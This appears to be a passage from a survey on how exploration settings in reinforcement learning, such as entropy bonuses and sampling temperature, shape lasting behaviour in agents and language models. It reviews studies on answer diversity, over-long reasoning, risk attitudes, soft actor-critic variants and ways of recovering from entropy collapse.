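Reversing out of a dead end also differs from dithering, because the model has already followed the route to its end. The mazes show that a policy can become less varied while getting better at changing course, so neither trait reliably indicates the other.

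### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* that narrowing was worst in environments whose states were least familiar to the model. They used PPO to train small language models on Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and Sudoku. The boards appear as strings of symbols. A Sokoban square has seven possible contents, but before this training a 1.5-billion-parameter model was as uncertain about each token of a board as if it were choosing among 164 equally likely options.

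The table gives success rates in percent before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. Pass@1 here is the success rate of the agent's most probable course of action, so it is close to a test with exploration off.

| Model | Sokoban, pass@1 | Sokoban, pass@8 | FrozenLake, pass@1 | FrozenLake, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |
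| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |

Pass@1 rose everywhere, while pass@8 fell in six of the eight cases, all except the smallest models on Sokoban. In Sudoku, most of the models initially solved nothing. Both measures rose in ALFWorld and in WebShop, an online shopping task. These environments use ordinary language, which the models could predict much more easily.

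The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's repeated attempts at Sokoban had become very alike. If eight attempts each had an independent 25.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed 91% of the time, but the model's actual figure was 34%. It solved roughly a quarter of the boards reliably and failed the rest in much the same way each time.

The team then had the models play by themselves and fine-tuned them on records of that play, with correct descriptions of the current and next boards filled in, before starting reinforcement learning. The same model then reached 59.8% at pass@1 and 69.5% at pass@8 on Sokoban, and 70.9% and 75.0% on FrozenLake. Chen and colleagues describe this as restoring exploration. Success rates improved, but eight attempts still solved few boards that one attempt did not, so the agents seem to have become more skilful without becoming much more varied. The comparison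 also shows that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning was enough to turn a fall in pass@8 into a rise, without changing how the model explored.

### An agent that became more exploratory

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make an agent do less. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project on training data for agents. They trained copies of one 8-billion-parameter agent on different sets of tasks and kept everything else the same. All runs used τ = 0.7 for sampling, with both clipping limits at 0.2 and no entropy bonus or KL penalty.

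Raoof and colleagues trained one copy of the agent on short programming puzzles, then gave it 100 problems from real software projects, three times each. It made 31% more tool calls than before training and corrected itself 1.14 times per attempt, up from 0.63. Its explicit reasoning more than doubled but was still short, rising from 30 tokens to 65. It solved 18 problems that it had failed before training and failed only one that it had previously solved. Elsewhere they describe the trained agent as compact, which is true of about a quarter of the attempts they compared but not of the average.

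Another copy, trained on freelance jobs graded by a language model, changed in the opposite direction. It became less hesitant, in the ordinary sense of the word. It made 8% fewer tool calls, wrote 42% less reasoning and corrected itself 59% less often. On one financial question, the agent took 113 turns before training and 12 afterwards.

The exploration settings were identical, so they can't explain why one agent expanded and the other contracted. Raoof and colleagues suggest that the puzzles were hard enough to reward extra effort without being hopeless. However, the two runs are less comparable than they seem. The starting agent corrected itself 0.63 times per attempt in one comparison and 19.7 times in the other, so the test tasks must have been very different.

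Raoof and colleagues also mean something different by "exploratory". They counted what the agent did within one attempt, whereas pass@8 and the forks in the reasoning trees measure differences between attempts. An agent could use ten tools in every attempt, for example, but always the same ten.

The busier agent also shows how exploration can turn into hesitation. As training continued, its average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.51 and then collapsed to about 0.14. By then the agent was thinking for much longer, using its tools less, and running out of time in about 80% of its attempts. The researchers tested a version from before the collapse.

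### Entropy and the word "wait"

Language models that reason at length often keep checking an answer they already have. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, looked for signs of this in the token probabilities of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Words such as "maybe", "perhaps", "wait", "check" and "hold" were especially common in the stretches of each solution where entropy was highest.

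They then cut the reasoning off at some of these points and asked for an answer. Dropping the last segment saved 27% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Dropping the last four saved 67% but lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. The final round of checking therefore added very little accuracy, but some of the earlier rounds helped.

Across reasoning models, too, higher average entropy tended to go with longer answers (Huang, Lu and Zhang, 2025, *PEAR*). The same paper found that entropy was higher while a model was reasoning than while it was stating its conclusion. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (Bin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the running average of entropy through answers to school mathematics problems. In models that answer briefly, it rose at first and then levelled off or fell. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on, it kept climbing, in one example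 even after the right answer had appeared about a third of the way through.

Further reasoning can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) took models that reason about images and made them answer after every reasoning step. The models lost a right answer by continuing to reason on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions with free-form answers. Stopping each model at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average. Most of the later errors came from faulty logic or from misreading the image, and few came from arithmetic.

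That figure overstates the benefit of early stopping, because finding the first right answer requires knowing which answer is right. A model that guessed again among four options at each of ten interruptions would guess correctly at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should then cause more right answers to be lost on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, but they found fewer. This is a reasonable defence, though it doesn't rule out some lucky guesses. They also found that a practical rule for stopping early shortened answers but didn't reduce the number of right answers lost.

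### Does entropy cause the hesitation?

Difficulty may explain part of the pattern, since a model is likely to be both less certain and more long-winded when it struggles with a problem. But it can't explain differences between answers to the same problem. When Jiang and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem, the longer correct answers had higher entropy than the shortest correct one. The lengths that Caldarella and colleagues recorded also suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, since their models often wrote a great deal on problems they could solve with little or no reasoning.

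Bin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers blocked tokens such as "Wait" and "Hmm" while a model was writing, and its answers became 27% to 51% shorter. This shows that writing these words leads to more reasoning, but not that high entropy leads a model to write them.

A simple calculation gives reason to doubt that link. Suppose that after finding an answer, and again after each extra check, a model starts another check with probability p and otherwise stops. On average it makes p/(1 − p) extra checks. At p = 0.5, the entropy of the decision is at its maximum of 0.69 nats and the model makes one extra check. At p = 0.8, the entropy is 0.50 nats and the model makes four. At p = 0.95, the entropy is 0.20 nats and the model makes nineteen. So above p = 0.5, the model hesitates more as the entropy of its decision falls. With greedy decoding, it would keep checking until something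 else in the text brought p below 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues assume in their formula that the chance of further reasoning always rises with entropy. The mazes provide a small counterexample, since entropy fell during RLVR while the probability of turning back at a dead end rose.

The strongest evidence that entropy matters comes from experiments that train against it. PEAR is a reward that, for a correct answer, works out roughly as

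1 − max( 0, H(reasoning) − H(conclusion) )

where each H is an average entropy per token. A correct answer with 0.5 nats in the reasoning and 0.2 in the conclusion earns 0.7. If the reasoning has only 0.3 nats, it earns 0.9. This acts like a negative entropy bonus on the reasoning, except that GRPO applies it by favouring whole answers. The researchers trained three models on school mathematics and tested every version at τ = 0.6.

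| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after GRPO | Tokens after PEAR | Accuracy before | Accuracy after GRPO | Accuracy after PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,853 | 4,341 | 3,016 | 64.4% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8,614 | 7,596 | 3,498 | 81.1% | 83.1% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,751 | 7,113 | 3,476 | 84.0% | 84.4% | 83.1% |

The shorter answers are a lasting effect of training, and the entropy term must cause most of the difference, since the versions differ mainly in that term. How it shortens answers is less certain. If the short correct answers to a problem already tend to have lower entropy, rewarding low entropy also rewards short answers. The model could then learn to stop earlier even if entropy played no part in its hesitation.

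Jiang and colleagues' method lowers the advantage of high-entropy tokens that appear in a correct answer beyond the length of the shortest correct one. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, it cut the average answer from 3,917 tokens to 2,103, while accuracy slipped from 92.7% to 91.7%. As a control, they penalised the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Answers shrank further, to 1,734 tokens, but accuracy dropped to 88.5%. This suggests that high-entropy tokens are not the special cause of long answers, and that high entropy is more useful for finding the reasoning a model can do without.

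Bin and colleagues come closest to testing an exploration setting directly. They rewarded Qwen3-4B for ending on a low running average of entropy and varied the sampling temperature during training. On easy problems, the finished model's answers averaged 606 tokens after training at a temperature of 0.8, 456 at 1.2 and 391 at 1.5. More randomness in training led to less deliberation on these problems, but there was no steady trend on hard ones. The result may not hold for ordinary training, because they computed entropy at the sampling temperature, so raising the temperature also changed the reward.

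Together, the experiments suggest that entropy is highest where a model could either continue or stop, and that the length of its answer depends on which it usually does. An exploration setting could affect this, but lowering entropy alone could make either one more likely.

### Attitudes to risk

Research on risk is even less directly related to exploration settings. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six open models a 13-question test that financial planners use with clients. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and several gambles, the riskiest being a 5% chance of $100,000. Higher scores mean more appetite for risk. The researchers asked the questions in neutral wording, then told the models to be aggressive or cautious. They also had the models choose between pairs of lotteries and looked for a formula to predict the choices.

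| Model | Kind | Neutral | Aggressive | Cautious | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |
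| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled reasoning | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

With neutral wording, every model scored in the test's average range. The instruction-tuned models scored 2 to 4 points lower than their base versions, making them slightly more cautious, but they differed more in how well they followed directions. Switching a one-sentence instruction from cautious to aggressive moved the Llama base model's score by about 10 points and its instruction-tuned version's by 27, so the risk attitude measured here is hardly a fixed trait.

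The instruction-tuned models also chose between lotteries more predictably. Wang and colleagues conclude that base models and "RLHF-aligned" models are harder to describe with standard theories of choice. The claim about RLHF doesn't follow from these six models, because both instruction-tuned models had also been trained on human preferences and so don't show the effect of instruction-tuning alone. The distilled reasoning model, whose choices were the least predictable, was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers and had no reinforcement learning of its own.

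Low predictability could also come from random sampling. If a model picks the riskier lottery 60% of the time on every question, its behaviour follows a simple rule, but the best possible forecast of its choices is right only 60% of the time. If the researchers sampled the answers, a model that spreads its probability widely would look inconsistent even if its preferences were stable. They could distinguish a hedged preference from a confused one by reading the probability of each option directly.

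The researchers showed that training can give a model a risk attitude. They used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two given answers, to train each model to choose lotteries as a particular kind of investor would. On new lotteries, the models made the intended choice 85% to 98% of the time. A model trained to seek risk also scored higher on willingness to take financial risks in a separate questionnaire, but its answers about health, ethics and social life changed much less. Direct preference optimisation learns from a fixed set of examples without exploring, so a lasting preference for risk can come from the training data alone.

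No published study seems to have trained a language model under several exploration settings and then measured its attitude to risk. The closest evidence is the slight risk aversion that Delétang and colleagues noticed in small networks, but they never varied the exploration. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks with different entropy coefficients, then offer each copy the same choices between gambles and sure amounts. The outcome is hard to predict from simple learners, because more exploration can make them either more or less cautious.

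## Exploring without keeping the side effects

Some researchers have tried to keep the benefits of exploration without the habits it can leave behind. They remove entropy from one part of the algorithm, reduce it during training, or use a separate model to explore. Their results also help show where a trait is stored. If removing entropy from the value estimates prevents a habit, for example, the habit probably came from those estimates.

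### Entropy in the policy but not in the values

Soft actor-critic rewards entropy in the current state when it updates the policy, and counts future entropy when it estimates values. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) tests two variants. SACLite keeps entropy in the policy update but removes it from the value estimate. SACZero keeps entropy in both but subtracts its running average from the value estimate.

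In the simplest task, an agent starts at the left end of a row of five squares and loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches the right end. At each step it chooses a number between −1 and 1, and it moves right only if the number is at least 0.8. An agent that chooses uniformly at random from this range has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. At α = 0.2, this entropy adds a bonus of about 0.14 per step, which exceeds the 0.05 penalty, so the agent gains by never finishing. With α fixed at this value, soft actor-critic made almost no progress, while SACLite and SACZero learned the task. All three succeeded when the agent could keep collecting the entropy bonus at the right end.

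A walking task gives a clearer example of a habit that outlasted the bonus. A two-legged robot could earn 300 points by walking to a distant goal, and lost 100 if it fell. After about a million training steps, the robot trained with soft actor-critic began doing the splits and staying there until time ran out, which let it collect the entropy reward without falling. The algorithm was lowering α automatically, and the entropy reward began to fade at about 1.2 million steps. The robot was still doing the splits at 2 million steps, when that reward was very small. It took a long time to recover, whereas robots trained with SACLite and SACZero soon got past this stage.

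The three methods differ only in how they treat entropy in the value estimate, so that difference probably caused the habit. It then lasted for hundreds of thousands of steps with little support from the bonus. Staying down still avoided the penalty for falling, which may be why the robot was slow to change.

Removing entropy from the values also helped on several other tasks. SACLite did much better than soft actor-critic on two of four robot-arm tasks, and about equally well on four standard running and hopping tasks. In a set of navigation tasks, the robot was allowed to break a safety rule at most once every 2,000 steps on average. Soft actor-critic still exceeded this limit at the end of training on the two object-pushing tasks, while SACLite and SACZero met it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changing entropy reward made the values harder to learn. A bonus that made the pendulum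 and hopper more cautious can therefore make an agent less cautious when it has to learn safety as a separate goal.

SACLite was also robust in a small test. After training agents to cross an open area, Yu and colleagues put an L-shaped wall in the way. SACLite averaged 9.68 points and soft actor-critic 9.46. Both agents were still sampling their actions, so randomness could have helped them get around the wall, as it may have in Eysenbach and Levine's obstacle test.

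In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) made the same change to a discrete-action version of the algorithm. On 20 Atari games, removing entropy from only the value estimate greatly improved scores. Keeping it there could also work, but only with a fixed α tuned for each game. When they also removed entropy from the policy objective and made one policy update at a time, the policy's entropy fell sharply and scores dropped to about zero, where 1 is human level. With ten updates at a time, some of their alternative methods recovered to around human level without any entropy term, so an entropy bonus is not the only way to prevent collapse.

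Entropy in the value estimate therefore seems to cause most of the unwanted preferences about where to go. Entropy in the policy update can also have lasting effects. The PPO agents that controlled chaotic systems probably had no entropy in their value estimates, but those that started with an entropy bonus generally stayed more robust long after it ended.

### Reducing the entropy coefficient

Even if lowering α to zero would remove a harmful preference from the optimal policy, the agent still has to unlearn what it learned while α was high. *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends multiplying α by a number slightly below 1 at every update. On the row of five squares, if α started at 0.2 and the multiplier were 0.999, the entropy bonus for a random policy would exceed the step penalty for about the first 1,000 updates. During those updates the agent would learn not to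 finish, and it would then have to unlearn this.

On simulated robots, the same paper found that a shrinking coefficient generally worked better than a constant one. A large starting value harmed learning because the entropy term outweighed the reward. But *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that reducing entropy too quickly makes the policy deterministic while it still has much to learn.

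Soft actor-critic's automatic rule for setting α can have this problem. According to *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026), the rule first lowers α so fast that the policy becomes nearly deterministic, then raises it again, so the policy has to readjust. The paper's own schedule only lowers α, and lowers it more slowly while rewards vary a lot.

Removing the bonus can also expose a bad habit that randomness was hiding. *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020) describes a tower-climbing agent whose entropy coefficient fell steadily to zero during training. The agent sometimes got stuck at the corner of an exit door, where it put so much probability on moving forward that it could hardly escape. The paper suggests this as a possible reason for the agent's worst runs. A little more randomness would probably have freed the agent, but moving forward was already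 its policy's most likely action. The learning rate also fell to zero, so the agent had less and less chance to correct the mistake.

Yu and colleagues warn that early distortion may be irreversible even if α later becomes tiny. In their walking robot, it was at least slow to reverse. But some of these lasting effects are useful, so Massiani and colleagues advise against reducing α where robustness matters.

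### A separate model that explores

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, gave the job of exploring to a separate language model. Their method, Exploration-Distillation, starts with two copies of the same model, an explorer and a student. The explorer's reward for a correct answer is

1 + λ · novelty

and for a wrong answer it is −1, with a small penalty in both cases for answers that come close to the length limit. Wrong answers earn no novelty bonus, because otherwise the explorer could gain by writing original nonsense.

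A small network measures novelty by learning to predict the output of a second network, whose random weights never change. Both networks take the language model's internal activity as input. The predictions are worst for unfamiliar solutions, so the prediction error serves as the bonus. An entropy bonus rewards randomness whether or not the resulting solution is new, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about entropy bonuses.

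After training the explorer, Punjwani and Goldblum kept only answers that were correct, finished within a token limit and had no repetitive loops. They fine-tuned the student on the shortest such answer to each problem, using up to 500 answers per round. They then trained the student with DAPO, rewarding it only for correctness.

The whole process used 300 reinforcement learning steps, 200 for the explorer and 100 for the student, with 64 answers per step. A single round used λ = 0.5. The full version divided the same number of steps among several rounds and explorers, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds. The table shows average scores in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, with pass@1 first and pass@64 second.

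| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
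| Exploration-Distillation, full | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

Exploration-Distillation beat ordinary DAPO on every model, even when DAPO ran for four times as long. Adding the novelty bonus directly to DAPO slightly lowered both scores. It also left the model worse than before training, as measured by tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. Punjwani and Goldblum call these losses modest and report that the student avoided them. The damage therefore seems to stay in the weights of the model that receives the bonus, and doesn't pass to a student trained on a few hundred of its good answers.

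Variety seems to pass to the student. For Qwen3-1.7B on one set of competition problems, entropy per token was 0.25 after DAPO and 0.39 after the full method, although the student never received a novelty bonus. The student's solutions also used more distinct approaches. But more exploration by the explorer didn't always make the student more varied. At λ = 0.5, the explorer gave an average of 12.6 different final answers per problem and its student gave 9.9. At λ = 2, the explorer gave 23.6 and its student gave only 7.9, fewer than the untrained model's 8.9. These problems have one right answer each, so most of the explorer's extra answers must have been wrong, and the filter removed them.

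The improvement in accuracy also depends on the filter. On AIME 2024, DAPO scored 50.1% with the smallest model. Teaching the student from unfiltered answers and then training it with DAPO gave 49.8%, as did teaching it from filtered answers without further training. Only filtering followed by further training did better, at 52.8%. Separating the two models is therefore not enough to explain the gain. A comparison with a student taught by an explorer with λ = 0, using the same filter, would show how much the novelty bonus itself contributed.

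The student's reinforcement learning also used only a fifth of the learning rate used for the explorer and for DAPO. Smaller updates alone might have protected its general ability.

### Asking for different approaches

Another way to explore is to ask a model for several approaches to a problem and then have it carry out each one. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. In GROOT, the model draws up a tree of possible decisions and follows different branches, while in verbalized sampling it lists approaches with estimated probabilities. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own correct answers to hard programming problems. They then tested it with ordinary prompts that no longer asked for variety, so any extra variety had to come from the trained weights.

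The table shows average scores, in percent, before and after further reinforcement learning. The scores are for hard problems from two benchmarks that the model had not trained on. A problem counts as hard if the original model solved it in at most two of 64 attempts. Each sampling method used four samples per training problem.

| Source of the training answers | Pass@1 before | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 after |
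|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 10.9 |
| GROOT | 1.4 | 15.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Verbalized sampling | 1.8 | 17.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 |

Part of the advantage remained after reinforcement learning. At pass@64, GROOT's lead over ordinary sampling shrank from 10.3 points to 7.1, and verbalized sampling's lead shrank from 12.3 to 5.1. On new problems from the benchmark used for training, GROOT's lead fell from 10.7 points to 2.4. In a repeat of the experiment with a Nemotron model of about the same size, all versions reached similar final scores after reinforcement learning, although those trained on varied approaches got there sooner.

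Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 when generating the training answers had a smaller effect. With four samples per problem, it raised the fine-tuned model's pass@64 from 5.2% to 8.0%. Using 64 samples per problem at that temperature gave 7.9%. So an exploration setting used only to create training data can measurably change the fine-tuned model, but training on deliberately different approaches changes it more.

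Correct answers were not essential. Gurung and colleagues also trained models only on the wrong answers from GROOT and verbalized sampling, and these models reached 12.8% and 14.8% at pass@64. A program that fails its tests can still demonstrate a useful approach. Filtering for correctness added about three points, and it also helped in Exploration-Distillation.

### Raising the sampling temperature after training

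Raising the sampling temperature is an easy way to restore a model's entropy after training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a trained model had an entropy of 0.22 on one set of competition problems at a temperature of 0.6. At 0.9, its entropy was 0.47, about the same as for the model before reinforcement learning. But two models with the same entropy can spread their probability over quite different answers.

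*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different temperature would help a trained model solve more problems. It compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained using GRPO on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled pass@1 but left pass@256 unchanged. The trained model's pass@256 was higher at its original temperature of 0.6 than at 0.4 or 0.8. This is a narrow range, and the sampling rule excluded the least likely tokens, so the test could have missed some rare solutions.

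Combining the trained model with the original produced more variety. At each token, the combined system used the trained model's top choice if it differed from the original model's, and otherwise sampled from the original model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Distinct openings in 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3% | 61.6% | 15.6 |
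| Trained | 19.8% | 61.4% | 3.2 |
| Combined | 19.0% | 67.5% | 9.7 |

The combination kept most of the accuracy gain and solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did. Picking one model at random for each whole answer, with a 92% chance of the trained one, gave the same pass@1 but only 61.5% at pass@256. Much of the narrowing therefore seems unnecessary for the improvement in accuracy. However, the combined system needs more compute because both models run at every token. Its lead over the original model at pass@256 could also be due to chance.

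Temperature did even less in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which studied models trained to predict people's survey answers. Direct preference optimisation had made the answers of one 70-billion-parameter model much less varied. Moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1 changed only 3.7% of its predictions and raised the measure of spread from 0.50 to 0.51. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from its unaltered probabilities, so the probabilities lacked variety. Higher temperatures might have recovered some of it, but the study didn't test them. GRPO on the same survey data barely reduced the spread, so the loss depended on the training method.

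Another result is encouraging, but it concerns a model before this kind of loss. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had further reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, the original model could not catch up by drawing many samples at one temperature. With samples pooled from several temperatures, each model left three problems unsolved, two of them the same. So varying the temperature can bring out solutions that a model still has, which is easier than restoring ones that training has made extremely unlikely.

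### Training a narrowed model further

New training data can restore more variety than changing the temperature can. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the meaning of answers varied at different stages of training for Olmo 3, an open family of language models. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples from two other models removed 62% of the original variety, averaged over 15 tasks. The developers then made a different version by fine-tuning this narrowed model on broader data, and that version regained about 40% of the lost variety.

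A later reinforcement learning stage had much less effect. In the reasoning version it restored about 5% of the lost variety, while in the version trained on broader data it removed a little more. Making the reasoning model answer without writing out its reasoning restored almost nothing, so the narrowness did not come from the format of the answers. The researchers observed existing models and did not change exploration settings. Most of the loss happened before reinforcement learning began, so exploration settings could not have caused that part.

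In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a 1.5-billion-parameter model collapse by rewarding it for certainty without checking whether its programs worked. One of their four rewards was negative entropy, which amounts to training on a negative entropy bonus alone. Answers typically shrank from about 7,300 tokens to 1,000 or fewer, and entropy fell by at least 80%. The researchers then tried to retrain the models with 40 steps of GRPO, using a reward for correct programs. GRPO without any certainty training reached 15.4% on the programming benchmark. The table shows the best scores after retraining.

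| Certainty reward | Retrained from step 50 | Retrained from step 105 | Entropy at step 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from an even distribution | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.14 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 14.6% | 14.2% | 0.13 |
| Negative entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% | 0.13 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 14.3% | 13.9%, then 12.9% | 0.08 |

The paper concludes that late collapse is hard to reverse because low entropy leaves too little variation to learn from. Its results only partly support this explanation. Three models had almost the same entropy at step 105, but only two nearly recovered. The third had earned its reward by lowering the probability of all unlikely tokens, which may have left the alternatives less likely than its entropy suggests. The retraining was also short, and two of the late models were still improving when it ended. The scores measure accuracy, so they don't show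 how much variety came back.

More exploration during the certainty training didn't prevent the damage. For all four rewards, models trained at a sampling temperature of 1.2 finished with lower accuracy than those trained at 0.8. A higher temperature gives the model more varied answers to learn from, but the reward still trains it to prefer the ones it is already sure of.

Some engineers go back to an earlier version of the model instead of trying to repair a collapsed one. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent that could keep running long, nearly identical searches after its entropy collapsed. The training system checks for a lasting fall in entropy together with a reward that has stopped rising, since a fall in entropy alone may just mean the agent is learning. When it detects both, it restores the last version from before the collapse and continues training with a stronger entropy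 bonus and a lower learning rate.
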